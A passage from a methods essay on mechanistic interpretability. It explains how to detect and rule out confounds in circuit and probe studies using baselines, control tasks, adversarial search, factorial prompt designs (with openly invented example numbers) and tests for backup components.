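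The properties can include token frequency and style as well as words. Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, which let them control how common their prompts' tokens were. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares human-written and machine-written texts by counting attributes such as formal language, a neutral tone and technical references.

Any such list is limited to the properties someone thought to compute. A word count of the indirect object prompts quickly reveals the shared "and", but not that the giver is always the last person mentioned, because word counts don't capture relations between words.

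### Predicting the result from the surface alone

A baseline depends less on the researcher's guesses, because a classifier can look for useful cues by itself. The idea comes from research on natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports or contradicts the hypothesis. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tests classifiers that see only the hypothesis, on ten datasets. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that one such classifier beat always guessing the most common label by 35 percentage points, even though the task should be nearly impossible without the premise. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left cues in their wording.

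Such a result is easy to overinterpret, as the second title suggests. It shows that a cue exists but not that a model uses it, and models that saw both sentences still used the premise. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of these methods, adds that a successful baseline doesn't identify the cue.

A failed baseline can also mislead, because a trivial cue may lie in the combination of two sentences and not show up in either one alone. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a classifier that saw only a hypothesis such as "The young boy is crying" gave the wrong label. Adding the last noun of the premise, "camera", was enough to correct it. In the training data, premises that ended in "camera" contradicted hypotheses about crying, presumably because people smile at cameras.

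For probes, the usual baseline is a classifier that counts the words in each text and gives less weight to common ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has a sensible rule for using it:

gain = best probe accuracy − accuracy of the strongest baseline

The baselines there include always guessing the most common label, counting words, and using simple features such as a question's length and its number of digits, commas and capitalised words. The probe is evidence about the model's internals only to the extent that it outperforms these baselines.

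The advantage of probes over text-only baselines varies widely in recent results. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), sycophancy probes on Gemma-3-12B beat word counts by only 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.97 for the probe and 0.83 for word counts, which can't handle phrases such as "not bad". In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes that predict which capabilities a query requires were 79% accurate on 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, against about 62% for three text-only baselines. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for reasoning operations beat the text-only classifiers overall, but not for breaking a problem into parts, which models tend to express in stock phrases.

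A weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), the activations of 22 models beat a baseline built from claim length, hedging words and token frequency by 11.3 points. But word counts did better than the activations, and adding the activations to the word counts helped in none of the 22 models. Without the word-count comparison, the study would have seemed to find a representation of evidence strength. A baseline's strength also depends on the number of training examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count baseline for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000.

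Some benchmarks test whether a model can find the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong, but a step's position alone can be enough to predict the label. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one of them, τ-bench, replaying the run could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the step is labeled by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up, so always choosing the last step is almost always right. On the verified failures alone, the best position-only rule did little better than chance.

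All these baselines detect properties that vary with the label. They can't detect a constant, because a word that occurs in every prompt doesn't help predict the prompt's label. For circuits, the suspected confound is usually a constant, so the classifier should instead be trained to distinguish the prompts from reference text. The words it relies on most are then candidates for the inventory.

The same change helps when the target is an activation. Suppose a researcher fits

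a(x) = α + β₁·s₁(x) + β₂·s₂(x) + …

where a(x) is a component's activation on text x and each s is a surface property, such as whether the text contains "and". If s₁ is 1 for every prompt, the data determine only the sum α + β₁, just as confounded families determined only b + g. Adding reference sentences without "and" separates the two. A large β₁ is then a reason to intervene, for instance by inserting the word into ordinary text, as researchers did with "wait".

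### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it is good at learning. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measures this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, for example one random label for each word in the vocabulary. The activations can't represent these labels as such, so a probe succeeds only by memorising which word has which label. The useful quantity is

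selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Researchers can adapt the method to a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might detect only position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average for the two models, so position alone can't explain their performance.

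Shuffling labels within each template or source would test those confounds in the same way, but only if the researcher has already named the property and it varies across the prompts.

### Searching for the worst failures

A circuit can do well on average and still fail on particular prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for such prompts with three published circuits. For each prompt, they ablated everything outside the circuit, using activations from a second prompt, and measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the model's. Their measure was the KL divergence, a sum over all possible next tokens t:

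D = Σ M(t) · log [M(t) / C(t)]

M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to t, and D is 0 when they agree exactly. With 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, they had a million pairs for each circuit:

| Circuit | Average D | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Next parameter in the description of a Python function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
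| A later year ("The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17") | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst failures often had something in common. For the indirect object circuit, many involved a romantic gift (a kiss or a necklace), plausibly because parts of the model outside the circuit are active only in romantic contexts. The dataset had only eight possible gifts, so other objects may cause failures just as bad. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst cases had the same replacement prompt, with a parameter called "file". The year circuit's failures were less interesting, since they occurred where few later years were possible, such as after 94.

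The averages are high partly because this test was harsher than the usual one, in which the two prompts differ only in their names. Here the place and the gift could also differ.

They also calculated how many prompts such a search needs. The highest D among 59 random prompts is above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability, because the chance that all 59 fall below it is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Using the sample's 99.5th percentile as a bound on the true 99th takes 1,049 prompts. Both numbers are small, but they apply only to prompts from the same generator. The search varied the names, places and gifts in a template that always joined the names with "and", so testing more pairs could not show what happens without that word.

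Finding a constant requires changing the words that the template holds fixed. Trying 20 substitutes for each of 15 fixed words gives only 300 new templates, and a program could run them all and rank them by D. Some would change the task or make no sense, so someone would have to read the worst-ranked ones.

A search that ranked prompts by faithfulness would tend to find prompts on which the model barely responds. Faithfulness divides the circuit's behaviour by the model's, so it becomes extreme when the model's response is close to zero. If a change of prompt shifts the model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, though the two shifts differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found a prompt on which |1 − faithfulness| was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections but about 80 for a larger one. They showed that such extreme values mostly come from a near-zero denominator.

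More recent work replaces sampling with proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes circuits whose output provably stays within a tolerance δ of the model's for every input in a region, such as all points within a distance ε of a set of known examples. The proof rules out failures in that region that testing a finite sample could not. But the guarantee covers small numerical changes around the examples, and replacing "and" with "alongside" swaps one token's vector for another's, which would probably leave the region. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a related approach, in which researchers build simpler networks to stand in for a model, and concludes that these networks are fragile under adversarial inputs.

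Causal scrubbing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also recommends, tests the explanation as well as the circuit. It swaps activations between inputs that are equivalent under the explanation, and the model's behaviour should stay the same. Searching for prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree can miss a wrong explanation. If both rely on the last capitalised word, they will agree on every prompt, even if the circuit is wrongly labelled "country". Scrubbing can reveal that the label is wrong, but only if some of the swapped inputs lack the confound.

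### Describing the prompts with a language model

A language model can notice properties that nobody has written a program to count. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built a system that takes two collections of text, A and B, and describes how they differ. It works as follows:

1. Show GPT-3 a few random samples from each collection, along with the purpose of the comparison, and ask for hypotheses, such as "mentions family". Repeat with new samples until there are 60.
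2. For each hypothesis h, have a second language model estimate T(h, x), the certainty from 0 to 1 that h is true of text x.
3. Calculate V(h), the average of T over A minus the average over B.
4. Discard any hypothesis for which a t-test gives a p-value above 0.001.

People then check the surviving differences on texts that the system has not seen. This second step makes the method useful, because language models propose many differences that do not exist.

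To look for a shared confound, A would be all the prompt families together and B would be reference text. If B were random web pages, prompts about capital cities would differ from it mainly in topic, so it is better to use natural sentences that pose the same task, such as passages from novels in which someone gives something to someone else. The purpose given to the system also matters. Zhong and colleagues tested their system on 300 artificial problems in which A and B differed in a relevant way and also in a more conspicuous, irrelevant one, such as language. Stating the purpose made the system right 12% more often, because it ignored the irrelevant difference. Confounds are irrelevant differences of this kind, so the instruction should ask for differences unrelated to the task.

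Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the system finds correlations, not causes. It also bases its hypotheses on small samples. If a language model wrote the prompts, a similar model may not flag their style as unusual.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use features instead. They run each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,000 labelled features are active anywhere in it. They then subtract one collection's feature frequencies from another's to get a list of differences. This costs between an eighth and a half as much as asking a language model.

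They also look for pairs of features that often occur together although their labels are unrelated. As a test, they hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 texts from the Pile. This method found the correlations. A language model given the same texts found them when the texts were in some orders and missed them in others.

On the Pile, the method linked features for questions and answers with features for software, and features for biography with features for category lists. The first link reflects Stack Exchange and the second Wikipedia, both of which are sources in the Pile. This suggests the method could help find source confounds, which are otherwise hard to describe.

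Their best example comes from the data used to train the model Tulu 3. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many model answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had missed this. Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit, and found that it used the phrase when a problem had several parts and a named character, even in some coding problems.

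The method can't find a regularity that no feature in the dictionary represents. It also keeps only each feature's highest activation in a text and discards the position, so it would miss a name that is always three words from the end.

### What stability scores can show

Researchers often compute stability scores already, and these are informative when they are low. How to read a low score depends on what varied.

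If only the sample of prompts varied, instability points to noise in the discovery method. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, and a popular method, EAP-IG, found noticeably different circuits in each. EAP-IG scores a connection by moving the input gradually from one prompt to another and averaging the connection's influence over equal steps. Wu and colleagues instead weighted each step by how much the activation changed, and the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. This makes the measurement more repeatable, but anything constant across the pool is still constant in all four samples.

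If a circuit changes when the wording varies, it depends on something in the wording. The clearest case is the near-zero overlap between the circuits for two groups of agreement templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since no one can try every template. They also tested whether sparse models, which have few non-zero weights, use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between the circuits for different templates rose with sparsity, but for one of the two tasks, overlap with the other task's circuits rose about as much.

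High scores are much harder to interpret. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found on a mixture of addition and box questions scored well on both tasks, but it was largely the two single-task circuits added together. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 55% were only in the box circuit.

Testing each circuit on the other variant's prompts reveals more. Of the 93 pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer both ways, 86 transferred one way, which may mean that one circuit contains the other. The remaining 7 transferred neither way. For the box questions in Qwen2.5-7B, faithfulness fell steeply between the first object and the eighth, but overlap fell more gently, from 0.60 to 0.76 between neighbouring positions to 0.41 between the first and the eighth.

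Rai and colleagues propose clustering examples first and then finding a circuit for each cluster. For each example, they score every connection in the model and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. They record which connections were kept as a list of ones and zeros, compress the list to 20 numbers, and cluster the examples with a standard algorithm. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, each of the seven clusters contained examples from only one task. In the seven pairs of task variants where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, 87% to 100% of examples fell in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random ones.

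Clustering can't reveal a pattern that is the same in every prompt. If a connection responds to a word that is in every prompt, it has a 1 in every example's list, so it adds nothing to the distance between any two examples and has no effect on the clusters. If some examples without the word were added, the connection could affect the clusters.

### General machinery

A component may also recur in every family because the model uses it for nearly everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components found in at least half of these. They then measured

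reuse = average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

The median was 88.6% with EAP-IG. For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit also did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. By the usual standards, these circuits are stable and important to their tasks.

The circuits of different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. On average, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Much of the overlap comes from whole feed-forward sublayers, which made up over 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the few attention heads that all the tasks shared had general-purpose roles.

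The discovery method affected the circuits more than the task did. Circuits that two different methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than half the overlap between circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

Individual neurons showed the reverse pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, but median reuse was only 3.9%. So high reuse seems to depend partly on how coarse the components are.

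These results suggest that a stability score needs a floor as well as a ceiling. The ceiling is the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data, as in the study of models that grade text. The floor is the overlap with an unrelated task. A researcher could rescale the score:

adjusted stability = (overlap between families − overlap between tasks) / (overlap between halves − overlap between tasks)

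If these overlaps are 0.62, 0.56 and 0.80, adjusted stability is (0.62 − 0.56)/(0.80 − 0.56), or 0.25. This is much lower than 0.62 because most of that overlap would be there for any task. The floor can also hide a confound. All six of Li and Subramani's tasks require a single token at the end of the prompt, so some of the "general" components may be specific to that format.

It also helps to check that a method can detect a difference when there is one. Makou and colleagues did this after finding that their circuits for common and rare tokens were interchangeable. They trained small models on a task in which a cue decides between two rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and showed that their method detected the difference. A researcher could test any of the methods here similarly by planting a known constant in the prompts and checking whether the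 method finds it.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of constants | Words, positions, lengths and sources that every family shares and other text often lacks | Properties nobody computed; whether the model uses them |
| Text-only classifier | Surface cues that predict a label or an activation | Constants, unless the data include outside text |
| Control task | How much of a probe's success comes from memorising, or from one chosen property | Properties that the control was not built for |
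| Adversarial search | Kinds of prompt on which circuit and model disagree | Prompts outside the search; a wrong description of a faithful circuit |
| Description by a language model | Properties that are hard to count, such as tone or who comes last | Anything the model does not notice in its samples |
| Comparison of feature frequencies | Unexpected correlations; traces of a source | Positions; concepts missing from the dictionary |
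| Stability scores | Noise in the method; dependence on wording that varied | Anything all families share; general machinery, unless there is an unrelated task to compare |
| Clustering of examples | Groups of examples that the model processes differently | Anything the model does for every example |
| Inserting or removing a suspected property | Whether the property affects the component | Properties nobody suspects |

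## How to build prompts that separate a mechanism from a confound

Once researchers suspect a particular confound, they can write prompts on which the two explanations disagree. This takes four steps:

1. State each description of the component as a rule that gives a prediction for any prompt.
2. Find prompts on which the rules predict different results.
3. Write down the predictions, including how large a change would count, before running anything.
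4. Run the prompts, and record the model's behaviour as well as the component's effect.

A label such as "country" or "positional" is often too vague for the first step. One check is whether a program could apply the label as a rule. Kissane and colleagues found a feature in a small model that seemed to mark words that "board" had followed earlier in the text, such as "black" when it appeared again after "blackboard". They wrote a program to find such cases and compared its results with the feature's activations. In a million tokens, the feature missed 68 cases that the program found. When they read these cases, they found that "board" was a poor prediction of the next word, often because another word fitted the pattern better.

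Researchers have to make predictions before seeing the results because they can reinterpret a vague description to fit almost anything. If a "country" head attends to the name "Maria", someone can always reply that the head picks out important proper nouns.

A test that separates two explanations may not rule out a third. For this reason, Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a second set of list prompts to distinguish a pointer to the answer from the answer itself.

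### Changing one property, keeping one, or crossing them

The simplest design changes one property of the prompt and keeps the rest fixed. Kissane and colleagues used it on two of GPT-2 small's induction heads. They suspected that head 5.1 needed at least two tokens to match earlier text, while head 5.5 needed only one. They took passages with long matches and replaced one earlier token so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

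The opposite design changes everything except one property. The experiments on the word "and" used both. The two designs answer different questions, as a case with two properties shows. Suppose that A and B are both present in every original prompt:

| What the component responds to | Remove only A | Remove everything except A |
|---|---|---|
| A | inactive | active |
| B | active | inactive |
| Either A or B | active | active |
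| A and B together | inactive | inactive |

The two tests distinguish all four rules only when used together. Telling a component that follows "either A or B" from one that is active on every prompt also requires a prompt with neither property. "Everything except A" covers only the properties the researcher thought of.

When more than two properties could explain a result, it is better to cross them, as Devbunova did with context and layout. A crossed, or factorial, design tests combinations of properties, so it can reveal an interaction, where the effect of one property depends on another.

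### Four suspects in sixteen cells, or eight

In the name-completion task, four properties are natural suspects:

| Suspect | + | − |
|---|---|---|
| A: connecting word | "and" | "alongside" |
| B: name order | recipient first | giver first |
| C: which name repeats | only the giver's | both |
| D: last word | "to" | "for" |

Fully crossing the four properties gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or cells. The fifteen original templates fill only two of them because they vary only name order.

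Sixteen cells are manageable, but each new factor doubles the number, so ten factors would need 1,024. A fractional design runs only some of the cells. Here, a researcher can keep the eight in which the product of the four factors' signs is plus. Statisticians write this rule, called the defining relation, as I = ABCD, where I stands for a column of plus signs.

The table lists these eight cells. The numbers in the last column are invented. They show how much the logit difference falls when a researcher ablates a certain attention head, averaged over many prompts with different names, places and objects.

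| Cell | A | B | C | D | Example prompt | Head's effect (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | When Mary and John went to the store, it was sunny. John brought a drink to | 2.1 |
| 2 | + | + | − | − | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was happy. John brought a drink for | 1.9 |
| 3 | + | − | + | − | When John and Mary went to the store, it was sunny. John brought a drink for | 0.5 |
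| 4 | + | − | − | + | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy. John brought a drink to | 0.3 |
| 5 | − | + | + | − | When Mary alongside John went to the store, it was sunny. John brought a drink for | 0.4 |
| 6 | − | + | − | + | When Mary alongside John went to the store, Mary was happy. John brought a drink to | 0.4 |
| 7 | − | − | + | + | When John alongside Mary went to the store, it was sunny. John brought a drink to | 0.5 |
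| 8 | − | − | − | − | When John alongside Mary went to the store, Mary was happy. John brought a drink for | 0.3 |

Some of the wording is there to avoid new confounds. "Brought" goes with both "to" and "for", so the verb can stay the same when the preposition changes. "It was sunny" has as many words as "Mary was happy", so repeating Mary's name doesn't lengthen the prompt.

Suppose the researcher had written down two predictions. If the head signals that the giver was the second person named, its effect should be large in cells 1, 2, 5 and 6. If it signals that the giver came after "and", its effect should be large only in cells 1 and 2. The invented results fit the second prediction.

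To measure each property's effect, the researcher subtracts the average of its four minus cells from the average of its four plus cells. For the connecting word, this is

A = (2.1 + 1.9 + 0.5 + 0.3)/4 − (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3)/4 = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8

The effect of name order (B) is also 0.8, while the effects of C and D are 0.15 and 0.05. If each cell has a standard error of 0.1, each effect has a standard error of about 0.07, so C's effect is borderline and D's is indistinguishable from zero.

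For the interaction AB, the researcher multiplies the signs of A and B in each cell and compares the plus and minus cells in the same way. This again gives 0.8, but here the missing eight cells matter. Because the four signs always multiply to plus, A times B has the same sign as C times D in every cell. The 0.8 is therefore the sum of two interactions, and these eight cells cannot show how much each contributes. The full list is:

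| Effect | Mixed with |
|---|---|
| A | BCD |
| B | ACD |
| C | ABD |
| D | ABC |
| AB | CD |
| AC | BD |
| AD | BC |
| ABCD | the overall average |

The same pattern applies to any experiment with this defining relation. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an industrial example that used eight runs to test how acid, catalyst, temperature and monomer concentration affect a product's stability.

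A chapter by Maghsoodloo recommends the defining relation ABCD over a three-letter one such as ABC, because the shortest word in the relation determines how badly effects get mixed up. With I = ABC, the effect of C would be mixed with the interaction AB. In the invented example, C's apparent effect would have been 0.15 + 0.8 = 0.95, and the researcher would have wrongly concluded that repeating the recipient's name makes a large difference.

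In the eight-cell design, the 0.8 more plausibly comes from the AB interaction, which would mean that name order matters only when "and" joins the names. A CD interaction would mean that the effect of repeating a name depends on whether the prompt ends in "to" or "for". One more cell can distinguish the two. For "When Mary and John went to the store, it was sunny. John brought a drink for", the effect should be about 2.0 if the interaction is AB and about 1.2 if it is CD.

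Changing one property at a time would have required only five cells, but each effect estimate would have used two cells instead of eight. With the same number of prompts per cell, the standard errors would have been twice as large. That design also could not show whether name order still matters when "and" is missing.

### Reading the outcome

When researchers remove a suspected confound, the component's effect is only half of the result, because the model may have stopped doing the task. There are four possible outcomes:

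| Model's behaviour | Component's effect | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| survives | survives | The component doesn't need the property | Test the next suspect |
| survives | disappears | The label is wrong, or a second mechanism has taken over | The two tests below |
| fails | survives | Something else in the task needs the property | Trace where the answer goes wrong |
| fails | disappears | The model relies on the property, or the prompt has confused it | Try a gentler edit |

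The last row says little about the component, since the model itself may have learned the shortcut.

Effects often shrink without disappearing, so the researcher should decide in advance how large a drop counts as evidence of a confound. They should also measure the component in the full model, because a circuit tested by itself can keep giving the right answer on prompts where the full model does poorly, as Nainani and colleagues found with repeated names.

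### When the behaviour survives and the effect does not

Suppose the model still answers Paris after "The capital of France, as Maria knows, is", but ablating the supposed country head no longer affects the answer. Some other part of the model must be producing the answer, and it is unclear whether the head was ever a country head.

To test the label, the researcher can change Maria to Peter and keep France. A head that follows the last capitalised word should now carry information about Peter, and patching its output into another prompt can show whether it does. A second test changes France to Japan and keeps Maria. If the head's output follows the person in the first test and ignores the country in the second, the label was wrong. If it responds to neither change, the label may have been right for the original prompts, and the researcher can then look for whatever replaced the head.

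To look for a replacement, the researcher can return to the original prompts, ablate the first set of components, and see which others become more important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a score. For a candidate component u and an ablated set S,

growth(u) = effect of ablating u when S is already gone − effect of ablating u in the full model

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's output distribution. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three main name movers changed the average logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because backup heads compensated. Ablating the name movers and the eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

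Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model. When they ablated three particular heads, their score ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC was only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

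If the components whose effects grow are also the ones that matter on the altered prompt, the new wording has probably shifted the computation to backup components. If different components matter, the model may be using a separate mechanism for the altered prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They propose that some components already oppose the main one in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. They tested the idea on models judging whether statements are true. Instead of deleting the main component's signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). For most later components, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

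contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main component, and a later component with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines at three strengths and tested them at two new strengths, where the median error was 9% of a component's range. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

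If a component's contribution rises from −2 to 0 on an altered prompt when another component stops contributing, it has stopped opposing the answer but hasn't started to produce it. Weakening the other component gradually can help distinguish the two cases, because the contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat until some threshold. The straight lines are good evidence against a sharp switch in the components tested, though Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves might also fit.

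Two circuits with different components may still implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on every condition before concluding that the mechanisms differ, as they did with common and rare tokens. They also warn against running this test with all of a component's outgoing connections kept if at least one belongs to the circuit. Doing so raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's connections, which could have made almost any two circuits seem interchangeable.

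### Objections to altered prompts

"When Mary alongside John went to the store" might weaken the head just because the sentence is odd. The best way to check is with a control edit that is equally disruptive but irrelevant to both descriptions. *Compared to What?* (2026) does this for medical vignettes by comparing each targeted edit, such as changing a patient's gender, with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. For gender, 98% of the paraphrases came close enough to the target number of changed tokens, and the edits had no significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The method works less well for heavy edits. Rewriting a vignette in colourful language changed a median of 53% of its tokens, and paraphrases usually changed fewer. This mismatch makes the targeted edit look more influential than it is, which is a good reason to keep edits small.

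An edit can also introduce a new confound. For example, "alongside" is rarer than "and", so the head might be reacting to rarity. Using several substitutes helps because they are unlikely to share every side effect. The risk is greater when a language model does the editing. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged 91.3% of a model's edits to research papers plausible, but only 79.4% minimal, meaning that they changed no more than necessary.

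*RATE* (2024), a method developed for studying models that score other models' answers, reduces this problem by rewriting each text twice. Suppose a language model rewrites a cheerful text as a gloomy one and also tidies the grammar. Comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effects of mood and grammar. Instead, the language model rewrites the gloomy version as cheerful again, and the method compares the two rewrites, which should both have tidy grammar. This works only if the side effects are similar in both directions.

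The third objection is that the edit may have changed the task. In the eight-cell design, "brought a drink for" may have done so, because the person after "for" isn't strictly an indirect object. If the head had failed only on those prompts, a defender of the original label could fairly have said that the label didn't cover them. The researcher should settle such questions before seeing the results, by asking people to complete the prompts and by stating which prompts the claim covers.

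### When to stop

The list of possible confounds is endless. For example, every prompt in the eight cells begins with "When", mentions exactly two people and is in English. If researchers had to rule out every possible confound, they could not make any claim about a circuit, even a well-supported one.

A more reasonable rule is to stop when no rival explanation is both plausible and untested. A rival deserves a test if it meets three conditions:

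- It predicts all the results so far.
- The component could compute it. An attention head in these models can't respond to a word that comes later in the prompt, for instance.
- There is some specific reason to suspect it, such as a feature that responds to the property or a similar circuit in which it mattered.

By this rule, work on the name-completion circuit should continue. The giver is the last person mentioned in all eight cells, and the behavior of two heads in the circuit suggests that this might matter. The opening "When" meets the first two conditions but not the third, so the researcher only needs to list it.

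Judging which rival explanations are plausible is the weak point, because interpretability researchers may share blind spots, as the biologists who modelled group selection did. It helps to ask people who didn't write the prompts to suggest rival explanations before they see the results. The decision to stop testing is also provisional, and testing should resume if a newly suspected confound meets the three conditions.

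Researchers can also stop testing earlier by making a narrower claim. Someone who claims only that a head works in sentences with "and" doesn't need to test "alongside". This is a respectable result, provided that the title and abstract state the same limit.

### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

Researchers who test models' behaviour have used small edits like these for years. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer. If a model relies on a shortcut that the edit leaves in place, it will keep giving the old answer. Around the same time, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had people revise film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment, then trained models on the revised reviews.

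Later tools automated the editing. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites several of them, including MiCE, which explains a model's predictions through minimal edits, and Polyjuice, which generates counterfactual texts for training and testing. DISCO uses large language models to generate counterfactuals, and CEval is a benchmark for comparing such methods.

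Testing a circuit or feature requires both edits that change the answer and edits that don't. Changing France to Japan while keeping Maria is a contrast-set edit, and a real country head should respond to it. Changing Maria to Peter doesn't change the answer, and the head should not respond to it. A component that passes only the first test may respond to both the country and the person.

### Reporting what stayed fixed

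Joshi and colleagues provide a checklist for interpretability claims that covers what the researchers measured and varied, whether the evidence is strong enough for the wording, which alternatives remain, and where the claim stops applying. It has no separate line for the properties that stayed the same in every prompt. Adding one would be useful because readers can rarely work out these properties from a few examples.

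For the invented head, assuming that the ninth cell came out near 2.0, a report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measured | Fall in the logit difference after ablating the head |
| Finding | About 2.0 when the giver's first mention follows "and", and about 0.4 otherwise |
| Varied | Connecting word, name order, whether the recipient's name repeats, last word |
| Held fixed | English; two people; the opening "When"; the verb "brought"; the giver as the last person mentioned |
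| Not separated | Single effects from three-way interactions |
| Plausible but untested | The head needs the giver to be the most recent name |
| Applies to | GPT-2 small, on prompts of this form |

A shorter claim, such as "this head tracks the giver", would be easier to remember but would omit the head's dependence on "and", and readers couldn't tell that every prompt mentioned the giver last.
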